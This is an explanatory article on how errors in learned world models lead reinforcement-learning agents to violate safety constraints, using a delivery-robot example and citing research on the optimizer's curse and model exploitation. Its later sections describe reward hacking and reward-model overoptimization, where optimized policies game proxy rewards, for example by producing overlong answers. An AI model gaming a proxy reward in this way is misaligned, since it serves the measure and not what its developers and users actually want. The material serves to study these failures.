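# How errors in learned models lead to constraint violations in reinforcement learning

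## Constraints, learned models and the gap between predicted and real cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller, or agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Trial and error is dangerous around people or fragile machines, so engineers often let the agent practise inside a model of the environment, typically a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the result of each action. They may also set a limit on harmful events such as collisions. If the model predicts too little harm, the agent can settle on behaviour that stays within the limit in the model but exceeds it in reality.

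### States, actions, reward and cost

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) informally sets out the standard description of a robot's task. The state is the condition of the robot and of the part of the world it is meant to control. An action is a command to the robot, and the dynamics determine how actions change the state. A policy maps states to actions, and a reward function scores the results. The robot often cannot read the state directly and has to infer it from observations, which are its sensor readings.

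Take a delivery robot that has to drive past a pillar to the far end of a corridor. The state includes its position, its speed and the place where the pillar stands. The actions are steering and motor commands, and the reward is higher the sooner the robot arrives. Reward alone favours cutting past the pillar as tightly as possible. An engineer could subtract a penalty for each collision, but would then have to decide in advance how many seconds a collision is worth. A common alternative is to keep a second account: a cost function $c(s,a)$ that charges a number for unsafe events, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$ for the total. The agent's problem becomes

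$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less; at $\gamma=0.99$ roughly the next hundred steps matter. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on transferring policies from simulators to robots, As, Qu and colleagues give collisions as a typical cost and reaching a goal as a typical reward. They value the formulation because it separates safety from the objective.

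During training, many algorithms add the cost to the objective with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and raise the weight whenever the agent exceeds its budget.

### A limit on the average and a rule for every step

The budget in a CMDP limits an average. If the delivery robot has a budget of 0.05 collisions per trip (ignoring the discount), a policy that hits the pillar once in twenty trips satisfies the constraint exactly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) points out that a policy can stay within its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. It proposes converting the remaining budget into a limit on each action as the robot acts.

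Other formulations are stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. A joint chance constraint caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. An instantaneous constraint requires the cost to stay below a threshold at every time step with probability 1, which for the delivery robot would mean no collisions ever.

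A budget sometimes implies one of the stricter conditions. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations. An undiscounted budget of 0.05 therefore caps the chance of a collision at 5% per trip, though no positive budget rules out a collision altogether. A budget of 3 sets no such cap. Discounting weakens the guarantee because a late collision counts for less than 1.

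The choice between a per-step rule and a budget affects how much model error a controller can tolerate. A single wrong prediction can lead to a violation of a per-step rule, while under a budget the errors have to add up to more than the margin the policy left below $d$. The budget is more common in this literature, and violating it means that the real expected cost is above $d$.

### Two ways to use a model

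A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. When a task has only a few states, an engineer can build one by counting how often each next state followed a given state and action in the records, and using that share as its predicted probability. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula, which assigns equal probability to every possible next state if the state and action never occur in the records. A neural network fit to the same kind of records by minimizing prediction error also returns a prediction for actions that nobody has tried, and in both cases the prediction looks like any other.

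"World model" usually means a learned dynamics model with a compressed internal state. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define it in *World Models* as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on the agent's actions. Feeding each prediction back into the model as the next starting point produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

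A controller can use such rollouts to plan. At run time it proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted reward and cost, and picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward that stays within the cost limit. It usually carries out only the beginning of that sequence, observes the result and plans again. Ibarz and colleagues describe a robot that planned this way with a model that predicted camera images. It used the same model to put an apple on a plate and to fold shorts. They also report that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which made performance inconsistent.

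An algorithm can also use a learned model to train a policy, by generating rollouts in the model and improving the policy on them as if they were real experience. The policy then runs on the robot without the model, but according to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it can retain the model's biases. When an engineer corrects the model, a robot that plans with it uses the correction in its next decision, but a policy trained on the faulty model retains the errors until someone retrains it.

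### Why safety researchers want models

In a model, the delivery robot can hit the pillar ten thousand times without damage to either. An agent that never experiences collisions has little to learn from about avoiding them. For As and colleagues, one of the main attractions of simulators is that agents can learn from unsafe interactions that would be catastrophic in reality. A perfect model would leave almost no safety problem to solve in training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) observes that finding a safe policy would be trivial if the true dynamics were known, since one could simulate each sequence of actions before trying it.

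Learned models are also used to test policies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in robots and other physical agents, argues that many of the most serious risks cannot be evaluated in the real world because the test could injure someone. One alternative is to generate the dangerous scene with a model. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests of robot policies in a video model with edited scenes. In one scene, a person's hand was near a block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the predicted video, the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The researchers then rebuilt the scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour.

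That is good evidence that a model can predict real hazards. But reproducing an accident the model predicted doesn't measure how often the model predicts a safe outcome where a real robot would cause harm. These missed hazards are the errors that lead to constraint violations.

### From model error to violation

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes past the pillar and a budget of 0.05 collisions per trip. The numbers are invented. "Imagined cost" is the expected number of collisions in the model, and "real cost" is the expected number in the corridor.

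| Route | Travel time | Imagined cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 14 s | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Middle line | 10 s | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Close pass | 7 s | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The model predicts too much danger on the middle line and too little on the close pass, perhaps because the recorded trips contain few close passes and the model underestimates how far the robot's rear swings out in a turn. Small errors like these can also grow over a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one.

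The planner wrongly rejects the middle line as too dangerous. That mistake alone would add no danger, because without the close pass the robot would take the wide detour and arrive four seconds later than on the middle line. But the close pass is the fastest route and appears to meet the limit, so the planner selects it. A route with an optimistic error, which makes predicted cost lower than real cost, is therefore more likely to be chosen than one with a pessimistic error, and the chance rises as the planner compares more candidates. Researchers call this model exploitation: optimization settles on behaviour that looks good in the model because the model is wrong about it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this formally for reward: a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the true dynamics rank them the other way round.

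The predicted cost of 0.03 is under the budget of 0.05, so the constraint holds in the model. In the real corridor, the expected cost is 0.20, four times the budget.

To write this down, it helps to treat cost as a function of both the policy and the dynamics, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Let $f^*$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned model. Then

$$\underbrace{C(\pi,f^*)}_{\text{real cost}}=\underbrace{C(\pi,\hat f)}_{\text{imagined cost}}+\;\Delta(\pi),$$

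where $\Delta(\pi)$ is simply the difference between the two costs, positive when the model is too optimistic about the policy $\pi$. A policy that passes the check in the model violates the real constraint exactly when $\Delta(\pi)$ is larger than the unused budget, $d-C(\pi,\hat f)$. For the close pass, $\Delta$ is 0.17 and the unused budget 0.02. Optimization works on both quantities in the wrong direction. It favours policies with a large $\Delta$, because their costs look low, and where speed and safety conflict it also uses up the budget, because unused budget is lost reward. Ma and colleagues trace the failure to the same omission: ordinary optimization in a learned model takes no account of how model error affects the estimate of cost.

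Not every error matters in this way. If the model had been equally wrong about a route too slow to be chosen under any forecast, the robot would have driven the same way. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" only if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as whether a plan counts as feasible or which action the planner selects. They also consider what happens before the prediction and after the decision. In one of their examples, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view, its internal state no longer includes the obstacle's location, and the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. What the robot observes afterwards can enter the data for the next model.

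### Why the violation appears only at deployment

Running ten thousand more rollouts of the close pass in the model would give a more precise estimate of the imagined cost, 0.03, but would not change $\Delta$. Checking the model's accuracy on recorded trips helps little if the robot rarely went near the pillar on those trips. Every check that uses the model to predict what happens next shares the model's error. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system under test. They warn that a planner with no violations in the model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

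As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Their baseline method, domain randomization, trains one policy across many randomly varied versions of the simulator so that it does not depend on any single version. The baseline policies met the cost constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the real machines. Averaging over many simulators did not remove the error they had in common. The evidence is narrow, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1, and the simulators used hand-built physics instead of learned dynamics.

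Real experience eventually corrects the model. In the basic procedure Ma and colleagues describe, the agent finds the best policy under its current model, runs it in the real environment to collect data, updates the model with all the data collected so far, and repeats. The delivery robot's next model would predict more danger from the close pass, but only after the robot had driven it and possibly hit the pillar.

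### Prediction error and specification error

A robot can also cause harm when its model is correct. Suppose the cost function penalizes only contact between the robot's base and the pillar, and the robot carries a long box that strikes a person standing on the other side. An accurate model would predict the collision, but the cost function would assign it no cost. Wang and colleagues distinguish this specification error, in which the reward, cost or constraint omits the hazard, from cost underestimation, a prediction error in which the cost function includes the hazard but the model predicts it to be smaller than it is.

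We can tell prediction error from specification error by asking what the planner would choose if it used the true dynamics instead of the learned model. In the example of the three routes, it would take the middle line and stay within budget. The robot with the box would drive as before, and its measured cost would stay under the budget even as it injured people, so strictly it would violate no constraint. More data and better predictions address prediction error, but a specification error remains until someone rewrites the cost function. Extra caution about the model's forecasts is not a dependable substitute, because it applies to a cost that omits the hazard.

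After a real accident, it is harder to tell what went wrong. A collision may come from a wrong forecast, a missing cost term or a motor that responded late, and Wang and colleagues caution that the collision alone doesn't show which part failed first. An investigator needs a record of what the robot observed, what the model predicted for each candidate plan, and which action the motors carried out.

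## Why optimization finds the model's favourable errors

In the example of the three routes, the model was badly wrong about the close pass. But a planner can exceed its budget even if the model is right on average about every plan, because the planner tends to select plans whose costs the model has underestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. It assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that for any single option the overestimates and underestimates average out. The decision maker should still expect disappointment, because the highest estimate is usually an overestimate.

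*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints a simple example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The gap grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

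A planner that minimizes cost faces the mirror image of this problem. Let $C_i$ be the real cost of plan $i$ and $\hat C_i$ its imagined cost. Assume that $\hat C_i$ equals $C_i$ on average, over all the models that different training data could have produced. Let $j$ be the plan with the lowest imagined cost and $k$ the plan with the lowest real cost. Then

$$\hat C_j - C_j \;\le\; \hat C_k - C_j \;\le\; \hat C_k - C_k .$$

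The left inequality holds because no plan has a lower imagined cost than $j$, and the right one because no plan has a lower real cost than $k$. The errors don't affect which plan is $k$, so the last term averages zero. The average of $\hat C_j - C_j$ is therefore zero or negative, and it is negative whenever the errors can change which plan has the lowest imagined cost. In that case, the chosen plan's real cost is higher on average than the model predicted. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

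### Twenty plans over budget

A constrained planner maximizes reward rather than minimizing cost, so the budget check does the selecting. Suppose that every available plan has a real cost of 30 and the budget is 25. The model's errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A plan passes the check if the model underestimates its cost by at least one standard deviation, which happens with probability 0.159. The chance that at least one of $n$ plans passes is

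$$1-(1-0.159)^n ,$$

which is 16% for one plan and 97% for twenty. On average, about three of the twenty pass. Every one of them breaks the budget, so it makes no difference which of them the planner prefers. Their imagined costs average 22.4, so a typical one doesn't even look like a close call.

A more accurate model helps, but searching more plans can cancel the gain. With a standard deviation of 2.5 in the model's error, the chance that at least one of twenty plans passes falls to 37%. With 200 plans, it rises to 99%. Sampling planners often compare hundreds of action sequences before each decision.

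Real model errors are rarely independent. Two routes past the same pillar, for example, share any error the model makes about that pillar. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each as likely to receive a high estimate as a low one. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are identical, in which case the average bias disappears. In the example of the twenty plans, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors lowers the chance of a false pass from 97% to about 65%. Perfect correlation lowers it to 16%, the same as for one plan, but when a false pass does occur, all twenty plans pass together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

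### When some plans are safe

The robot now also has a slow route with a real cost of 15, which it has driven so often that the model predicts the cost exactly. The other twenty routes are faster and still have a real cost of 30. A planner that minimizes predicted cost picks the slow route about 97% of the time. A planner that looks for the fastest route within budget picks it only when all twenty fast routes fail the budget check, about 3% of the time. The averages below are over many planning problems of this kind.

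| Fast routes examined | Chance that at least one passes | Average imagined cost of the choice | Average real cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 16% | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 58% | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| 20 | 97% | 22.1 | 29.5 |

The robot arrives sooner as the planner examines more routes, but its real cost nearly doubles. The predicted cost of the chosen route still never exceeds the budget.

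More search is less harmful when some of the fast plans are safe. We can add five fast routes with a real cost of 20, each of which passes the check 84% of the time. If the safe and unsafe routes are equally fast on average, the fastest route that passes is now unsafe about two times in five. So the risk depends heavily on how many of the fast plans are truly safe, and the planner doesn't have this information.

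The curse also weakens when the options' true values differ widely, though less than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, reports an average disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the original 0.22, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. When the values are two standard deviations apart, the corrected figure is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

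A planner can require a larger margin as the number of plans grows. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) compares 1,000 candidate solutions on a million random scenarios and corrects the winner's score for the number of candidates, because the candidate that looks best is the most likely to have drawn favourable scenarios. In the example of the twenty fast routes, the planner would have to lower the threshold on imagined cost from 25 to 16 to limit the chance of any false pass to 5%. With 1,000 fast routes, the threshold would have to drop below 11, and the planner would also reject the safe slow route. The correction also requires knowing how large the errors are. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* assumes that the scenarios are drawn from the true distribution, but a planner that checks its plans in a learned model has no such sample.

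Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically and combining it with a prior expectation. An engineer who knew that fast routes usually have a cost of about 30 would think a prediction of 22 was probably too low by chance. This method removes the bias if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from.

### The edge of the budget

Constraints make the selection effect more dangerous because maximizing reward pushes the solution towards the limit. Many algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier reduce the weight on cost when a policy is under budget. If taking more risk earns more reward, training then raises the imagined cost until it is close to the budget $d$. At that point, model error can cause a violation even without selection among plans. If the errors are symmetric around zero, a policy whose imagined cost equals $d$ has about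 an even chance of exceeding the budget in reality.

More data would shrink both the errors and the size of the violation, but the chance of a violation would stay near one half as long as the policy remained at the edge. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a similar effect for objectives estimated from samples, where the probability of an over-optimistic estimate does not vanish as the sample grows.

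Optimistic and pessimistic errors have unequal consequences. With an optimistic error of 1, a plan with an imagined cost of 24.5 has a real cost of 25.5 and breaks the budget. With a pessimistic error of 1, a plan with a real cost of 24.5 has an imagined cost of 25.5, so the planner only discards it, as it discarded the middle line. Discarding a safe plan can contribute to a violation indirectly, if the planner would have preferred that plan to an unsafe one.

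Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied engineering problems in which a learned function replaces a constraint that only an expensive simulator or experiment can evaluate. In one of them, the learned constraint can accept a pipe design that leaves part of a water network below its minimum pressure. The researchers set a safety margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of randomly drawn designs. The same margin covered the error for as few as 17% of the designs that the optimizer returned.

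They also prove that good coverage on random designs does not limit how often the chosen designs violate the constraint. In their construction, each design has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, between 0 and 1. The true constraint is $u+v\le 1$, but the learned constraint is $v\le 1$, so the model's error is $u$. A margin of 0.8 covers the error at 80% of random designs and tightens the learned constraint to $v\le 0.2$. If the objective rewards large values of both coordinates, the optimizer returns $u=1$ and $v=0.2$, which sum to 1.2 and always violate the true constraint. If the objective rewards small $u$ instead, the optimizer returns $u=0$ and the true constraint always holds.

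These were single design decisions, with no agent acting over time. Solutions often ended up at the edge. In two of the test problems, the learned constraint was binding at 64% and 70% of the returned decisions.

### How search reaches poorly known regions

The calculations so far assumed the same spread of errors for every plan. However, a learned model is usually least accurate where it has little data, because training penalizes errors only on recorded transitions. Suppose two plans have a real cost of 30, but the standard deviation of the error is 5 for a familiar plan and 15 for an unfamiliar one. With a budget of 25, the familiar plan passes the check about 16% of the time and the unfamiliar plan about 37% of the time. Unfamiliar plans are therefore more likely to pass even though they are no safer.

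As a sampling planner tries more varied action sequences, it finds by chance some that the model overrates. Some planners then sample a second batch near the best of the first, which concentrates the search around any large optimistic error already found.

Training a policy by gradient also leads it to regions where the model's errors are favourable. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the policy would alter the imagined return, which is the total reward predicted by the model. This is the sum of the real return and the model's error, so both contribute to the gradient. Early in training, much of the gradient may come from real improvements. Once the policy has made those improvements, more of the gradient comes from the error, so further training can raise the imagined return while the real return falls.

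Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, reported an early safety failure of this kind. He drew on the work of "dual control" researchers in the 1970s, who had already recognized that a controller could cause a disaster by assuming that an inaccurate model was perfect. His task was to move a simulated cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it, with a penalty of one million for dropping the pole. He fit a model to 50 data points from a simple balancing controller, then calculated the best policy as if the model were correct. The policy succeeded from a starting distance of 12 units but dropped the pole when the cart started farther away. According to Schneider, the best path in the model strayed far from the data.

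He then changed the calculation to average over the uncertainty in the model's predictions. The new controller started 17 units from the target and did not drop the pole in any of three successive trials. It began very cautiously and sped up as it collected data, and its cost on the task fell from 12,393 to 6,270. The earlier controller had broken a rule it was supposed to obey when it dropped the pole, but this happened in a simulation, and the comparison rests on a handful of runs.

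*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), a method for learning control from very few trials, built on Schneider's work. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used "model bias" to mean the assumption that a learned model is accurate enough to stand in for the real environment. They wrote that far from the data, a model's predictions are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence". PILCO's model predicts a range of possible next states, and the method carries that uncertainty through its long-term predictions. On a physical cart, it learned to swing a pole upright and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience.

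When the researchers kept the model's average prediction but removed its uncertainty, the method failed to learn the same task in simulation. The early data contained no states near the goal, and the model's predictions there were useless. The experiment had no safety limit, so it shows a loss of performance, not a constraint violation. It also does not show that the errors were favourable, since a planner can also fail because its predictions are uninformative.

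Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) described the selection effect more directly in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. They studied the standard procedure of alternately fitting a model and training a policy, using neural networks for both. The policy often moved into regions with little data, where the model's predictions could err "to the policy's advantage". They argue that ordinary safeguards against overfitting are insufficient because these help a model predict states similar to its training data, and policy optimization steers away from such states.

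Kurutach and colleagues also considered stopping training early, once the policy no longer improved from a separate set of starting states. This helped only in part, because they still evaluated the policy with the same model, which tended to repeat its errors. They instead trained several models on the same data and stopped a few updates after fewer than 70% of them predicted an improvement. They tested six simulated movement tasks without a cost limit, so the "catastrophic failures" they attribute to the standard procedure are losses of reward.

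## What model exploitation shares with reward-model overoptimization

Optimization can exploit errors in a learned reward much as it exploits errors in a learned dynamics model. Chatbot developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In this case the error is in the score rather than in the predicted future. Researchers have measured how the damage grows as optimization continues.

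### Goodhart's law and learned rewards

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law concerns proxies, which people optimize when they can't directly optimize what they care about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

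Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they recorded the proxy and gold scores.

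With both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. This is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

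The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

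The optimizer's curse explains only part of this pattern. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy. It ends up lower than the proxy predicts, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will produce answers longer than anyone wants. The delivery robot's close pass involves a similar error, since the model's forecast was worst where there were few recorded trips.

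### What later work added

Those experiments used GPT-3 models, but later papers also report the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve from reinforcement learning to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

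The effect of the policy's size is less certain. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still cites this two-size comparison as the evidence that policy size has a weak effect.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They analyse a simplified problem in which the gold reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

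$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, though plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted answers sampled in advance, so the rule still needs to be tested with human labels and a trained policy. The rule also applies to comparisons between answers and does not specify how many recorded transitions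 a world model needs.

### When two models disagree about which policy is better

The ranking-based definition of exploitation in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a precise form. Let $T$ be the true dynamics, $T'$ the learned dynamics, and $J_T(\pi)$ the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under $T$. For a given reward function and set of policies, the two models are exploitable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

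$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The main theorem holds for any policy set that contains an open subset, which is roughly a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable. A model is trivial if it gives all policies the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. So when neither model is trivial, an imperfect model either preserves the entire ranking or reverses at least one pair of policies.

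The proof compares gradients, which measure how value changes with small changes to the policy. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, $x$ and $y$, and the true value rises at a rate of 1 in each. The model's rate is correct for $x$ but is 1.1 for $y$. If $x$ increases by 0.0105 and $y$ decreases by 0.01, the true value rises by 0.0005 but the model's predicted value falls by 0.0005, so the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order.

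A change of this kind always exists unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. In a finite environment, value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients were aligned throughout even a small region, they would be aligned everywhere. The two models would then be equivalent, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that they are not.

Ignoring bad policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too.

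### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had proved the corresponding theorem for rewards four years earlier. They call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite order under the same dynamics.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which reverses the owner's preference. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between two fixed lists of rooms, but it does once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on this proxy and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, although always cleaning the kitchen is worth twice as much to the owner.

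The same proof does not work for dynamics. A policy's value is linear in the reward, because it is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits. It is not generally linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one changes the visits at every later step. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it is on a track, and stays on with probability $p$ each time. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value is $1/(1-0.9p)$, which is 1.8 at $p=0.5$ and 10 at $p=1$. At $p=0.75$ it is 3.1, far below 5.9, the midpoint of those two values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses the argument about ratios of polynomials, which also covers rewards.

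The paper also proves that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking. If the models rank two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite order, one can keep the true dynamics and write a new reward that favors the states and actions $\pi'$ visits more often than $\pi$. This reward ranks $\pi'$ higher, as the faulty model did, but it need not match the model's other rankings.

Reward hacking cannot always be redescribed as model exploitation. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on which button it presses. Two reward functions can assign the highest reward to different buttons, but errors in predicting where the robot will go cannot change the value of a policy that always presses the same button.

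For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, the optimized one and a reference.

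The guarantee fails for dynamics. The paper's counterexample has three policies, of which one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls between them whatever the dynamics. All transition models rank these policies in the same order, so no non-equivalent pair exists. The shared ranking also rules out exploitation, so the counterexample gives no reason to think that a planner choosing among a few fixed routes must be misled. The paper leaves open which finite policy sets allow a useful, unexploitable model.

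### What the theorem means for a cost budget

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. It also requires the policy set to contain an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. A family of controllers with only a few adjustable settings usually contains no such subset.

More importantly, the theorem counts any reversal, even the difference of 0.0005 in the example above, and it does not show that training will find one. Skalse and colleagues likewise say of their own result that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their criterion too restrictive and proposes a definition based on the correlation between proxy and true reward. To exclude small reversals, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a weaker definition that ignores disagreements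 below a chosen size. It also derives a planning horizon within which larger disagreements cannot occur.

The paper argues that preserving the order of policies is the natural notion of safety for a world model. For a cost budget, i​t is neither necessary nor sufficient. The theorem applies to cost as well as reward, since both are sums over visited states and actions, but a budget depends on the size of the cost. Take a budget of 25 and three policies, with invented numbers:

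| Policy | Real cost | Imagined cost, model A | Imagined cost, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Medium | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Fast | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Model A is exploitable because it reverses the slow and medium policies, but it still puts the fast policy over budget, so any policy that passes the check is safe. Model B ranks all three policies correctly, which makes it unexploitable, but it halves every cost, so the fast policy passes with a predicted cost of 15 and exceeds the budget in reality. Whether a model is exploitable therefore doesn't determine whether it leads to constraint violations. The theorem is good evidence that no ordinary amount of training data will make a model's rankings perfect, but it gives no estimate of how often a constrained planner will exceed its limit.

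### Staying close, being cautious and collecting new data

One remedy for overoptimization is to keep the policy near well-understood behaviour. Developers often do this by adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

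*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates when to stop optimizing a proxy from an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors. Stopping there can lose true reward, because most of the reward functions within that limit would have kept rising. For a robot with a cost budget, staying close to a familiar policy also requires that policy to be safe. If its real cost is already 24 against a budget of 25, even a small change can exceed the budget.

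Conservative estimates allow the policy to move further but lower its score where the model is uncertain. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates for reward models, often taken from several models trained for the same task. The equivalent for a safety constraint is to raise the predicted cost in unfamiliar states. Both methods restrict what the agent can do without correcting the model.

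Retraining the reward model on new data as the policy changes can correct overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with fresh labels for each round, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Two rounds gain $0.69\,\beta d$, and doubling that gain takes four rounds in total. The formula assumes that the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant between rounds, which they did not test.

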